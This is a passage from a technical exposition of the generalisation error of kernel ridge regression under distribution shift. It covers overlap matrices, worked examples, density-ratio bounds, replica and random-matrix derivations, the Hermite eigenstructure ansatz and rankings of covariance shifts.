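Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, rederived the formula from the same mean and covariance, but let the target have different coefficients, ã_ρ, on the test distribution. The bias then uses ã_ρ − L_ρa_ρ in place of r_ρ. The variance does not change, because it depends only on the training data. Their formula also adds the noise in the test labels and the mean square of any part of the test target that the eigenfunctions cannot express.

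This extension covers concept shift. Suppose a mode has a coefficient of 0.3 in training and 0 in testing, and its learned fraction is 0.98. With an unchanged coefficient, the mode would contribute about 0.00004 to the bias. With the change, it contributes 0.294², or about 0.086, even if the inputs have not shifted. More training data raises this contribution towards 0.09, because the regression learns the outdated coefficient more accurately.

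### Residuals that add or cancel

The off-diagonal entries of O affect only the bias, because random errors in different coefficients are uncorrelated. Their effect is easiest to see in the kernel cos(π(x − x′)) from the first section, whose eigenfunctions are √2 cos πx and √2 sin πx when the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. Suppose that the test inputs are instead uniform between 0 and ½. Each eigenfunction still has a mean square of 1, but their product now averages 2/π, or about 0.64. The overlap matrix is

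| | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 0.64 |
| Sine | 0.64 | 1 |

The diagonal has not changed, so γ′ equals γ and the variance stays the same. The bias is now r₁² + r₂² + 1.27r₁r₂. If both residuals are 0.1, it rises from 0.020 to 0.033. If one is 0.1 and the other is −0.1, it falls to 0.007.

Between 0 and ½, the sine and cosine are both positive, so if the fitted function underestimates both coefficients, the two errors add up. If it underestimates one and overestimates the other, the errors partly cancel. Over the whole training range, these two effects balance.

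Since every learned fraction lies between 0 and 1, each residual has the same sign as its target coefficient. The target cos πx + sin πx therefore has a larger error under this shift than cos πx − sin πx. Without the shift, their errors are equal, and so are their cumulative powers C(ρ), which depend only on the squared coefficients. When O has off-diagonal entries, predicting the error also requires the signs of the coefficients.

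### A worked example

Suppose a kernel has ten strong modes with eigenvalue 0.1 and a hundred weak modes with eigenvalue 0.001. We train on P = 50 examples without label noise, using a ridge of λ ≈ 0.0137, which gives κ = 0.1. The target has total power 0.9 in the strong modes and 0.1 in the weak modes, spread evenly within each group.

The learned fractions are 5/5.1 ≈ 0.98 for the strong modes and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33 for the weak ones. The other quantities follow:

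γ = (10 × 0.98² + 100 × 0.33²)/50 ≈ 0.414

rᵀr = 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.67² ≈ 0.0448

E₀ = 0.0448/(1 − 0.414) ≈ 0.0765

The next three shifts have a diagonal O. For a linear kernel, doubling the spread of the test inputs in one direction quadruples the corresponding entry of O, and halving the spread divides the entry by four. The last column gives the error divided by the target's mean square on the test inputs, which is the error of predicting zero everywhere.

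| Test distribution | γ′ | Bias | Variance | Error | Error relative to target's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.414 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.0765 | 7.6% |
| Weak modes × 4 | 1.081 | 0.178 | 0.083 | 0.261 | 20% |
| Strong modes × 4 | 0.991 | 0.046 | 0.076 | 0.122 | 3.3% |
| Weak modes × ¼ | 0.248 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 3.3% |

When O is diagonal, the error is a weighted sum over modes. In the matched case, the strong modes together contribute about 0.015 to the error and the weak modes about 0.061. Each shift multiplies one of these contributions by 4 or by ¼.

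Quadrupling O on the weak modes raises the error the most, even though they hold only a tenth of the target's power. The regression has learned just a third of each weak coefficient, so nearly all the bias lies in these modes, and the shift multiplies it by four.

Quadrupling O on the strong modes barely changes the bias, because the residuals there are tiny. Almost all of the increase in error comes from variance. With only 50 examples, the unlearned part of the target in the weak modes acts as noise in the estimates of the strong coefficients, and the shift amplifies those random errors. A calculation based only on the average fitted function would miss this increase.

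Quartering O on the weak modes lowers the error by 60%. The fitted function is no more accurate, but the test inputs now give less weight to the modes it fits poorly.

The last two shifts give the same relative error because their overlap matrices differ only by a factor of 4, which multiplies both the error and the target's mean square. Because a shift can change both quantities, it can increase the absolute error while reducing the relative error, as quadrupling the strong modes does. Whether such a shift is harmful depends on which measure matters for the application.

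A shift towards the strong, well-learned modes is much less benign when the labels are noisy. Noise of variance 0.1 adds 0.071 to the error without a shift, 0.169 when the shift amplifies the strong modes and 0.185 when it amplifies the weak ones. The last two figures are close because the added error depends on the total of L_ρ² in each group, which is 9.6 for the ten strong modes and 11.1 for the hundred weak ones.

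More data can compensate for any of these shifts. With the same ridge and no noise, reaching an error of 0.0765 takes about 110 examples when the shift amplifies the weak modes, compared with 50 when there is no shift.

These comparisons keep the training distribution fixed and change the test distribution. When the shift amplifies the weak modes, training on the test distribution itself would give a larger error. The weak modes' eigenvalues under that distribution are 0.004 and their power is 0.4. Training there with 50 examples and the same λ gives an error of 0.293, compared with 0.261 from the mismatched training distribution. The learned fraction of the weak modes would rise only from 0.33 to 0.38, while their greater power would add more noise to all the estimates. Canatar and colleagues use the error formula to search for better training distributions, and they cite González and Abu-Mostafa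 (2015), who also found that mismatched distributions can outperform matched ones.

### A limit from the density ratio

The overlap matrix requires detailed knowledge of the shift. A much cruder measure gives an upper limit on the harm. Suppose that no input is more than B times as likely in testing as in training, so that p̃(x)/p(x) ≤ B everywhere. For any fitted function,

∫ p̃(x)(f(x) − f̄(x))² dx ≤ B ∫ p(x)(f(x) − f̄(x))² dx

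The shift can therefore increase the error by at most a factor of B. This holds for every training set, and so for the average over training sets. The bound does not rely on a Gaussian approximation, and it applies to any method of fitting f. The condition also implies that no eigenvalue of the overlap matrix O exceeds B.

The limit is nearly tight when the error is concentrated where the density ratio is highest. In the two-region example from the first section, the share of inputs from the worse region rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so B = 1.8. The error rises from 0.13 to 0.226, a factor of 1.74.

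The limit can be extremely loose in many dimensions. Suppose the worked example uses a linear kernel with independent Gaussian inputs. Halving the spread in the hundred weak directions makes the density at the origin 2¹⁰⁰ times as high, so B is about 10³⁰, even though the error falls. Doubling the spread instead makes the density ratio unbounded, so the limit no longer applies, but the error rises only 3.4-fold. The largest eigenvalue of O gives a much better limit when the spread doubles, a factor of 4. This is because the limit based on B applies to every possible error function, including one concentrated at a single point, whereas O describes only combinations of the kernel's eigenfunctions.

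Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, used B to derive guarantees for kernel regression with a ridge. For a kernel with D nonzero eigenvalues, a target of norm 1 and a suitable ridge, their bound on the shifted error is proportional to

B × (noise variance) × D × (log P)/P

Ignoring the logarithm, a shift with density ratio B may therefore require B times as many examples for the same guarantee. Ma and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on kernel regression's worst-case guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor.

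Such a guarantee covers every shift with the same B and every target of the same norm, so B is the only information about the shift it needs. However, it can be far from the error in a particular problem, and it requires a larger ridge: in the convention used here, λ must be at least ten times the largest value of K(x, x). In the worked example, K(x, x) averages 1.1, so λ would have to be at least 11, about 800 times the value used. The average-case formula has no such requirement, but it needs the full spectrum, the target coefficients and O. Ma and colleagues use a modified method for density ratios without an upper limit.

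### Searching for helpful and harmful test distributions

Canatar and colleagues tested the shifted formula on 1,000 MNIST images of 8s and 9s, with labels of −1 and 1. They drew the training examples uniformly from this pool. A test distribution was then a list of 1,000 probabilities, one for each image, and the overlap matrix was

O_ρσ = Σ p̃_i φ_ρ(x_i) φ_σ(x_i)

where p̃_i is the test probability of image x_i. The predicted error is a smooth function of these probabilities. The researchers adjusted them step by step to lower the predicted error, which produced a "beneficial" test distribution, and then repeated the search in the opposite direction to produce a "detrimental" one.

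The kernel was the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network of depth 3. The researchers checked the predictions by measuring the test errors of regression with this kernel and of trained networks with 2,000 hidden units per layer. Over 35 random trials, both sets of errors closely followed the predicted curves. The error was below the matched level on the beneficial distribution and above it on the detrimental one. Images with high probability in one distribution tended to have low probability in the other, and the two O′ matrices looked roughly like negatives of each other for the ten leading modes.

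This test is demanding in one respect, because the search used only the theory's predictions and would have exploited any large mistake in them about which images have high errors. It is easier in another, because the training and test distributions covered the same 1,000 images, so the shift changed only how often each image appeared. The experiment also shows the effect a deliberately chosen shift can have, which may differ greatly from the effect of a natural shift.

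### Why the best test distribution is a single point

With the training distribution fixed, the error depends linearly on O, and O depends linearly on the test probabilities. The error on any test distribution is therefore a weighted average of the expected errors at individual inputs. Putting all the test probability on one input x gives the expected error there:

e(x) = (Σ r_ρφ_ρ(x))² + [(ε² + rᵀr)/(1 − γ)] Σ L_ρ²φ_ρ(x)²/P

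A weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest member. The best test distribution therefore puts all its probability on the image with the smallest e(x), and the worst puts all of it on the image with the largest. (If several images tie, any mixture of them does equally well.)

Canatar and colleagues saw this in their searches. After a few steps, the test distribution was still close to uniform, but with more steps it concentrated around one image. The size of the improvement therefore depends on when the search stops, and the beneficial distribution is best seen as one point on a path from the uniform distribution to a single image. The measured errors again matched the theory, this time over 50 trials.

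They describe the final image as the one where the average fitted function is closest to the target. But e(x) also depends on the variance of the predictions at that image. If predictions vary widely between training sets, the expected error can be large even when the average prediction is exactly right.

The test error is zero for every target only if O = 0, which requires all the test probability to lie on inputs where every eigenfunction is zero. The linear kernel has such an input, the origin, where the target and every fitted function are zero. If all the test probability lies there, the error is zero regardless of how well the regression has learned the target.

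### Noisy images that the model misclassifies

In a further experiment, Canatar and colleagues trained a kernel model on a subset of MNIST and tested it on the same images with added noise. If the model had classified an original image correctly but misclassified its noisy version, they added the noisy version to the pool. These noisy images had zero probability in training, but the search could give them any probability in testing.

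The misclassified images received considerably less probability in the search for a low error than in the search for a high error. They were also among the least probable images in the beneficial distribution. According to the formula, then, they are test inputs that raise the error.

The researchers call these images adversarial, but the term usually refers to changes designed to fool a model. They added noise and kept the cases where it caused a mistake. This selection makes the result less surprising, because with labels of −1 and 1, a prediction with the wrong sign has a squared error above 1. The selected images therefore had large errors for at least one fitted model. The experiment shows that the formula also predicts a relatively high average error for these images, but it does not measure how well the formula would predict failures that nobody had selected in advance.

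The noisy images have zero probability under the training distribution, but the kernel still determines the eigenfunctions' values at these images from their similarity to the training images, as long as the eigenvalues are positive. As with inputs beyond the training range, predicting the error also requires the target's expansion to remain valid, which means it must still give the correct label after noise is added.

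Simon and colleagues used the same mean and covariance of the coefficients to calculate how sensitive the fitted function is to small changes in its input. They replaced O with a matrix of the average products ∇φ_ρ·∇φ_σ, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. This gives the fitted function's mean squared gradient. For small random noise with the same variance in every input component, the mean squared change in the prediction is approximately that variance times the mean squared gradient.

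Simon and colleagues tested the calculation with a polynomial kernel on spheres of increasing dimension, using targets of degree one. The predictions agreed well with the measured gradients, especially for large samples and high dimensions. They did not find that the fitted function had much larger gradients than the target, as a common view would suggest. On that view, high dimension makes models inherently vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input. Because their result is an average over inputs for a very simple target, gradients could still be unusually large at particular inputs.

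## How accurate the formula is and how its inputs are estimated

A prediction from the shifted error formula can be wrong because the formula is an approximation and because its inputs (the eigenvalues, the target coefficients and the overlap matrix O) have to be estimated from finite data.

### The replica calculation

Canatar and colleagues carried out their replica calculation in five steps:

1. Give every candidate function a probability proportional to exp(−βH), where H is the kernel regression objective divided by λ. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the fitted function.
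2. Let Z be the sum of exp(−βH) over all candidates. Adding a small extra term to H and differentiating log Z gives the properties of the fitted function.
3. Average log Z over training sets. The logarithm makes this hard to do directly, but Zⁿ ≈ 1 + n log Z for small n. The average of log Z is therefore the limit of (average of Zⁿ − 1)/n as n approaches zero.
4. Calculate the average of Zⁿ for whole numbers n. Here Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the same regression, which all share one training set.
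5. Treat the result as valid for every real n, and let n approach zero.

The last step is not rigorous, because a function's values at whole numbers do not determine its behaviour near zero. For example, adding sin(πn) to the average of Zⁿ would not change its values at n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but would add π to the limit. The method also assumes a sample so large that the error barely varies between training sets. However, Canatar and colleagues found in simulations that the formula's predictions were accurate with as few as several examples.

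At a random training input, the difference between a candidate function and the target is a weighted sum of the eigenfunctions' values. The fourth step needs the Gaussian approximation, which replaces the distribution of this sum with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. This is reasonable when many weakly dependent eigenfunctions contribute, because such a sum is nearly Gaussian even if its terms are not. Gaussian universality is the claim that kernel regression has the same error as it would if the eigenfunctions' values were Gaussian.

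### What random matrix theory proves

The error from one training set depends on the random matrix of similarities between the training inputs. A deterministic equivalent is a fixed expression that closely approximates such a random quantity for nearly every training set. For kernel regression without a shift, the deterministic equivalent of the error is the matched error formula. A theorem that proves this is stronger than one about the average error, because it also covers the single training set a user has.

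Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, proved such a theorem with explicit rates, and it allows infinitely many modes. With P examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formula's relative error is about 1/√P for the noise-free part of the test error and 1/P for the part due to label noise. For 10,000 examples, these rates are 1% and 0.01%. Because the errors are relative, the formula stays accurate even when the test error is very small.

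*A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) describes two restrictions on the theorem. First, quadratic expressions in the scaled eigenfunction values √η_ρ φ_ρ(x) must rarely be far from their averages as x varies. Independent values with light tails satisfy this condition, but most nonlinear kernels on the sphere do not. Second, Σ a_ρ²/η_ρ² must be finite for the target. This is much stricter than requiring the target to belong to the kernel's space, which only needs Σ a_ρ²/η_ρ to be finite. For example, if both the eigenvalues and the coefficients fall as 1/ρ², the target belongs to the space but the theorem does not cover it.

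Misiakiewicz and Saeed removed the second restriction and relaxed the first. Their proof treats the strongest modes, which need reasonably well-behaved tails, separately from the rest. The other modes can have heavy tails, as high-degree polynomials do, if their combined contribution to the similarity matrix is close to a fixed diagonal matrix. Weak modes add to the ridge through this same effect. They verified the conditions for kernels on the sphere that depend only on x·x′. They also compared the formula with simulations on a sphere and on MNIST, using up to 20,000 examples and no ridge, and found excellent agreement.

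Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) still assume the original concentration condition in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, where they analyse a model trained on another model's labels. They point to numerical evidence that theoretical predictions of this kind stay accurate well beyond the cases the condition covers, and leave a proof under weaker assumptions to future work.

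All of these theorems assume that the test inputs come from the training distribution. Combined with the density-ratio bound from the previous section, they also bound the error under some shifts, but they do not prove the formula for error under distribution shift.

Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*, derived the shifted formula without the replica method. They considered linear regression on Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ in training and Σ′ in testing. The error contains two copies of a random inverse matrix with Σ′ between them. Without a shift, the middle matrix is Σ, and the error at the end of training follows from results about a single inverse. With a shift, Σ′ may have different principal directions from Σ, so the product needs its own approximation, which they call a two-point equivalence.

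The result comes from expanding both inverses as series and summing the terms that matter in high dimensions. In the limit of long training, it has exactly the bias and variance terms of the shifted formula. An appendix extends the calculation to random-feature models, averaging first over the training data and then over the random features.

This agreement makes an error in the replica step unlikely for Gaussian inputs. But both derivations assume Gaussian behaviour, so their agreement does not support that assumption. Atanasov and colleagues' result also holds in the limit of large matrices and does not bound the error at a given sample size.

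### Where the Gaussian approximation fails

Karkada and colleagues write that the conditions for an exact result "emphatically do not apply to any realistic instance of KRR" (kernel ridge regression), but they report that the matched formula has small errors in practice, even for modest sample sizes. Liu and colleagues think the Gaussian assumption is unlikely to hold in practice. A few cases that can be solved exactly show how large the errors can be.

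The first case has a single mode, the constant function, because K(x, x′) = 1 for every pair of inputs. Kernel regression without a ridge then predicts the average label. The error from label noise is exactly ε²/P, but the formula gives ε²/(P − 1), which is 25% too high with five examples and 1% too high with a hundred.

The formula is only approximate for finite samples, even when the features are exactly Gaussian. For linear regression on N uncorrelated Gaussian inputs with P > N + 1, the exact error from noise is ε²N/(P − N − 1), while the formula gives ε²N/(P − N). The formula is least accurate near the double-descent peak. With N = 100 and ε² = 0.2, the earlier table gave an error of 2.00 at P = 110, where the exact value is 2.22. At P = 200, the formula gives 0.200 and the exact value is 0.202.

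Heavy tails combined with strong dependence do more damage. Suppose that each input belongs to one of 100 equally common categories, and that K(x, x′) is 1 for two inputs in the same category and 0 otherwise. Each eigenfunction equals 10 on one category and 0 on the others, and every eigenvalue is 1/100. This is the spectrum of the equal-eigenvalue kernel from the second section. Without noise or a ridge, the fitted function is exactly right on every category in the training set and zero on the rest. A category is missing from the training set with probability 0.99^P, which gives the exact error for a target of power 1:

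| Examples P | Formula | Exact error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.007 |

With Gaussian features, every example carries some information about every mode, so 100 examples determine 100 coefficients. Here each example reveals only one coefficient, and many examples repeat a category, so 100 examples cover only 63 categories on average.

A shift can expose a failure of this kind that matched tests would miss. Suppose that ten common categories make up 99.9% of the training distribution and one rare category makes up 0.1%. The target is 1 everywhere, and there are 1,000 noise-free examples. The formula gives zero error for any test distribution, because there are far more examples than modes. But 37% of training sets contain no example of the rare category. The actual matched error is 0.0004, which is easy to overlook in an experiment.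 If half of the test inputs come from the rare category, the error is 0.18. Good agreement between the formula and experiments without a shift is therefore weak evidence that the formula is accurate for modes that contribute almost nothing to the matched error but much to the shifted one.

### Eigenvalues and target coefficients from a dataset

For real data, Canatar and colleagues treat a dataset of M inputs as the entire training distribution, with probability p_i on input x_i. The integral equation for the eigenfunctions then becomes a matrix eigenproblem:

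Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) p_j φ_ρ(x_j) = η_ρ φ_ρ(x_i)

With equal probabilities, the eigenvalues are those of the similarity matrix divided by M, and each eigenvector has a mean square of 1. The target coefficients are averages of the labels multiplied by the eigenvectors:

a_ρ = Σ_i p_i φ_ρ(x_i) y_i

In the two-point example from the first section, the points have similarity ½ and labels 1 and 0. The eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25, and both target coefficients are ½. The eigenvectors depend only on the inputs, but computing the coefficients also requires a label for every input in the dataset.

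For M images, the time for a full decomposition of the kernel matrix grows as M³ and the memory as M². Karkada and colleagues typically needed 64-bit precision to obtain reliable eigenvectors. At that precision, a matrix for 25,000 images has 625 million entries and takes up 5 gigabytes.

The weak modes are the hardest to estimate. A different sample of inputs gives a slightly different similarity matrix, and in Liu and colleagues' bound, the resulting change in an eigenvector depends on the size of the change in the matrix divided by the gap between that eigenvector's eigenvalue and the others. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/ρ², the gap is 0.75 after the first and 0.0017 after the tenth, so the same change in the matrix can affect the tenth eigenvector over 400 times as much as the first. Mixing two eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues has little effect on the prediction if a_ρ and O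 use the same mixed eigenvectors, but mixing modes with very different learned fractions changes the prediction.

The dataset must also be much larger than the training samples whose error one wants to predict. Karkada and colleagues used a matrix built from 25,000 images to predict errors on new test images, and the predictions got worse as the training sample approached 25,000. This happens because a dataset of M images has at most M modes. Without a ridge, the equation for κ therefore gives κ = 0 at P = M, and the formula predicts that the regression learns every mode, even though new images contain variation that the dataset lacks.

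Label noise can also be mistaken for target power. Independent noise of variance ε² adds ε²/M on average to each squared coefficient, so it looks like target power spread over all M modes. If noise of variance 0.1 is counted as target power in unlearned modes, and the shift multiplies the mean square of those modes by 4, the calculation adds 0.4 to the bias, although label noise does not contribute to the bias.

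To save time, one can calculate only the leading modes. Karkada and colleagues then add the sum of the omitted eigenvalues to the ridge, on the grounds that the regression hardly learns those modes. In the example kernel with 300 weak modes, treating all of them this way changes κ only from 1 to 1.07. But this correction adjusts only κ, and the omitted modes can also add to the bias and to γ′. A shift may make these contributions large.

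### The overlap matrix from unlabelled test inputs

The overlap matrix O requires the eigenfunctions' values at the test inputs. If these inputs are not in the original dataset, the eigenfunction equation extends each eigenvector to a new input x:

φ_ρ(x) = (1/η_ρ) Σ_i p_i K(x, x_i) φ_ρ(x_i)

The estimate of O_ρσ is then the average of φ_ρ(x)φ_σ(x) over a sample of test inputs. It needs no test labels because, under covariate shift, the target stays the same and its coefficients come from the training labels. Unlabelled inputs are not enough to detect a concept shift, however. Dividing by η_ρ magnifies any error in an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue.

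The number of test inputs needed depends on how heavy-tailed the eigenfunctions' values are. If an eigenfunction's values are Gaussian on the test inputs, 1,000 inputs give a standard error of about 4.5% for its diagonal entry. For an eigenfunction from the 100-category example, the standard error is 31%, because only about ten of the 1,000 inputs fall in the relevant category.

An estimate of O from T test inputs also has at most T nonzero eigenvalues. If there are more modes than test inputs, some combinations of modes will appear to have no effect on the test error because they are zero at the sampled inputs. This is especially a problem when searching for the best or worst target. For a residual vector r chosen beforehand, the estimate of rᵀOr is unbiased, because it is the average of a squared function over the test sample.

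Part of the error under shift can be estimated without the eigenfunctions. The variance equals γ′ times (E₀ + ε²), where E₀ is the matched error, and generalised cross-validation estimates E₀ + ε² from the training set alone. It estimates κ as P divided by the trace of (K + λI)⁻¹, then multiplies κ² by the mean squared regression weight. Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved that this estimate of E₀ + ε² is accurate under their conditions, even without a ridge.

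The effect of label noise can also be computed directly. Noise of variance ε² in the training labels gives the prediction at a test input x a variance of ε² times the squared length of k(x)(K + λI)⁻¹. Averaging this variance over unlabelled test inputs gives the exact noise contribution to the error for that training set, with no Gaussian approximation. Only the noise-free part of the error depends on the target coefficients.

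### The Hermite eigenstructure ansatz

Karkada and colleagues proposed a way to avoid solving the matrix eigenproblem for rotation-invariant kernels. Their Hermite eigenstructure ansatz (an assumed form for a solution that one then checks) approximates the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions using only the kernel and the covariance of the inputs.

The method begins with the principal directions u_i of the inputs and the variances σ_i² along them. The rescaled coordinates z_i = u_i·x/σ_i then have variance 1. Next, it expands the kernel in powers of x·x′ on a sphere whose radius is the typical length of an input:

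K(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ c_ℓ (x·x′)^ℓ/ℓ!

Each proposed eigenfunction is a product of Hermite polynomials in the coordinates z_i. The first few of these polynomials are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. A product with degree α_i in direction i and total degree ℓ has the eigenvalue

η = c_ℓ σ₁^(2α₁) σ₂^(2α₂) …

For example, take two-dimensional inputs with variances 4 and 1 and the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2w²) with width w = 4. The ansatz gives z₁ an eigenvalue 1/4 as large as the constant function's, and gives both z₂ and the quadratic polynomial in z₁ eigenvalues 1/16 as large. The quadratic in z₁, the more variable direction, should therefore be as easy to learn as a linear function of z₂.

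Karkada and colleagues proved that the ansatz becomes exact for Gaussian inputs as the Gaussian kernel becomes very wide, and proved a similar result for kernels of x·x′ whose coefficients c_ℓ fall quickly. In practice, the width affects the accuracy. For one-dimensional Gaussian inputs with variance 4, the exact solution is known. With w = 4, each eigenvalue is 0.17 times the previous one, while the ansatz gives 0.25. With w = 10, the exact ratio is 0.037 and the ansatz gives 0.040.

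Predicting the test error also requires the target coefficients, which have to be estimated from labelled data. Karkada and colleagues did this by evaluating 30,000 polynomials on 80,000 labelled samples. On real images the polynomials are slightly correlated, and a simpler fitting method that ignored this overestimated the power in some modes. The researchers therefore made each polynomial uncorrelated with the earlier ones before measuring its coefficient. This step also takes cubic time, but its results apply to any rotation-invariant kernel, and 32-bit precision is usually enough.

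Tests of the predictions used CIFAR-5m (more than five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and small ImageNet images. The targets included polynomials of the image data and real tasks, such as separating vehicles from animals or odd digits from even ones. The predicted learning curves closely followed the measured ones for several kernels. For polynomial targets, the theory also predicted the number of examples needed to reach an error of 0.5, matching both its rate of growth and its constant factor.

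These results depend on the kernel and on how the images were prepared. The Laplace kernel and the neural tangent kernel need inputs of nearly equal length, which requires variance spread over many directions. The effective dimension, (Σσ_i²)²/Σσ_i⁴, measures this spread, and a value of about 20 was usually enough for the Laplace kernel. To reach such values, Karkada and colleagues partly equalised the variances of the images across directions and rescaled each image to the same length. Without the rescaling, the Laplace kernel's predictions on real tasks were poor. The Gaussian kernel worked at much lower effective dimensions.

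The ansatz also requires the inputs themselves to be roughly Gaussian, a stronger assumption than Gaussian universality for the eigenfunctions. It worked best on CIFAR-10, less well on SVHN and MNIST, and worst on a table of mushroom characteristics, where it captured only the rough trend. It may therefore be less accurate on simpler data than on complex images.

Karkada and colleagues took their training and test images from the same distribution, so their experiments do not test the ansatz under a shift. In principle, the ansatz could also supply O. If the test inputs are Gaussian and have twice the training spread along u₁, the mean squares of the first three Hermite polynomials in z₁ rise from 1 each to 4, 20.5 and 118. Small errors in the high-degree modes could therefore cause large errors in the prediction.

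The ansatz is also unreliable far from the training data. Hermite polynomials grow without limit there, but a Gaussian kernel's true eigenfunctions with nonzero eigenvalues fall towards zero because the similarity to every training input falls towards zero. Using the polynomials would therefore greatly overstate O for a test distribution that reaches far beyond the training inputs. Extending the dataset's own eigenvectors with the kernel avoids this error, but it brings back the computation needed to solve the matrix eigenproblem and the poor estimates of weak modes.

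## Which covariance shifts help or hurt in linear and random-feature models

For most kernels, finding the eigenfunctions takes heavy computation. In linear regression they are the principal components of the training inputs, so the training and test covariance matrices are enough to describe a shift. We can therefore study which kinds of shift raise the error in general, instead of calculating the error for one shift at a time.

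### The overlap matrix for two covariances

Let the inputs have mean zero, with covariance C in training and C̃ in testing. The target is β·x and the kernel is x·x′/D. If the training inputs have variance σ_ρ² along the principal direction u_ρ, the overlap matrix that Canatar and colleagues derive is

O_ρτ = u_ρᵀC̃u_τ/(σ_ρσ_τ)

This is the test covariance measured in units that give the training inputs a variance of 1 in every direction. For example, the first section compared a distribution with variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation to one with variances of 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5. If we train on the first and test on the second, O has diagonal entries of 0.625 and 2.5 and off-diagonal entries of 0.75. Both distributions have a total variance of 5, but the test inputs vary less in the direction where the training inputs varied most, and more in the direction where they varied least.

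A direction in which the training inputs do not vary has σ_ρ = 0 and no eigenfunction, so O does not cover it. Its contribution to the error has to be added separately.

### Training inputs that vary in only some directions

Canatar and colleagues solved a case that includes such directions. The training inputs have variance σ² in M_r of the D directions and none in the others, while the test inputs have variance σ̃² in all D. The squared target weights β_ρ² add up to 1, and S is the share of this total in the M_r training directions. Without a ridge, the error is

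E_g = σ̃² [1 − S·P/M_r + (ε²/σ²)·P/(M_r − P)] for P < M_r

E_g = σ̃² [1 − S + (ε²/σ²)·M_r/(P − M_r)] for P > M_r

The error is proportional to the test variance σ̃² because the target and the fitted function are both linear, so any gap between them widens in proportion to distance from the origin. The target's mean squared value on the test inputs is also proportional to σ̃², so the relative error does not depend on σ̃².

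An error of σ̃²(1 − S) remains however large the sample. The training inputs do not vary along the absent directions, so the labels do not depend on the weights in those directions. The training data therefore contain no information about these weights, and the fitted function sets them to zero. For the same reason, the absent directions do not act as noise, unlike the inexpressible modes in the second section.

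Training on fewer directions can still give a lower error when data are scarce. With noise-free labels and P below M_r, each example lowers the error by σ̃²S/M_r, where S/M_r is the average squared weight per training direction. Adding directions with below-average squared weight reduces this average and therefore slows learning.

Canatar and colleagues illustrated this with D = 120 and a target that depends on 60 directions. They drew the target's weights at random, with variance 1 for the first 40 directions and 0.01 for the other 20, so the first 40 account for about 99.5% of the total variance of the weights. The table gives the error for σ̃² = 1 with no noise and no ridge.

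| Examples P | 30 training directions | 40 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |

Training on 40 directions is better than training on all 60 until there are almost 60 examples, even though the model never learns the last 20 weights. Using only 30 doesn't help further, because the average weight per direction stays the same and a quarter of the target becomes unlearnable. Canatar and colleagues used a small ridge of 0.001, which mainly smooths the corners of these curves. With 40 examples and 40 directions, the ridge raises the error from 0.005 to about 0.03.

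With noisy labels, the number of training directions also determines where the double-descent peak lies. In a second experiment, the target depended on only 40 directions and the noise had variance 0.1. Training on 40 directions put the peak at 40 examples, and training on all 120 put it at 120. Without a ridge, the error with 60 examples was 0.20 for the 40-direction model and 0.60 for the 120-direction model. With 40 examples, the 40-direction model was at its peak and did worse than the 120-direction model, whose error was 0.72. A well-chosen ridge removes both peaks.

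### An order of difficulty for shifts

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, looked for a rule that ranks shifts between more general covariances. Their model computes n random features, g(w_i·x/√D), from each input x. The weight vectors w_i are drawn at random and then held fixed, and g is a fixed nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The model then fits a linear regression to these features, which is equivalent to training only the output layer of a neural network with one hidden layer.

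The analysis assumes Gaussian inputs, with P, D and n all growing large in fixed proportions. In this limit the model can learn only linear functions, so the analysis uses a linear target. The target's weights are random and independent, with the same variance b² in every direction.

For each principal direction ρ of the training data, the diagonal entry O_ρρ is the ratio of the test variance σ̃_ρ² to the training variance σ_ρ². A shift is hard if this ratio never rises as σ_ρ² increases and the total variance is at least as large in testing as in training. It is easy if the ratio never falls as σ_ρ² increases and the total variance is no larger in testing than in training. The same rule can rank two shifts against each other, with the second shift's test variances replacing the training variances.

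The shifted error formula explains why this ranking works. Because the target weights are independent, the off-diagonal entries of O average out. For linear regression without noise or a ridge, the bias and variance then combine into

E_g = b² Σ σ̃_ρ²(1 − L_ρ)

Test variance in a given direction adds to the error in proportion to the fraction of the target that the model has not learned in that direction. This fraction is largest in directions with little training variance, so moving test variance towards them raises the error.

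The worked example in the third section nearly meets the assumption about the target, since its squared weights differ by only about 10% between strong and weak modes. Quadrupling O on the weak modes is a hard shift, and it more than tripled the error. Dividing O by four on those modes is an easy shift, and it lowered the error. Quadrupling O on the strong modes is neither hard nor easy, because it puts a larger share of the variance in the well-learned directions but also increases the total variance almost fourfold.

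Label noise can upset the order. With noise and a ridge, the cost of one unit of test variance in a direction with learned fraction L becomes

b²(1 − L)(1 − L + qL), where q = 1 + (ε² − b²Dλ)/(b²Dκ(1 − γ))

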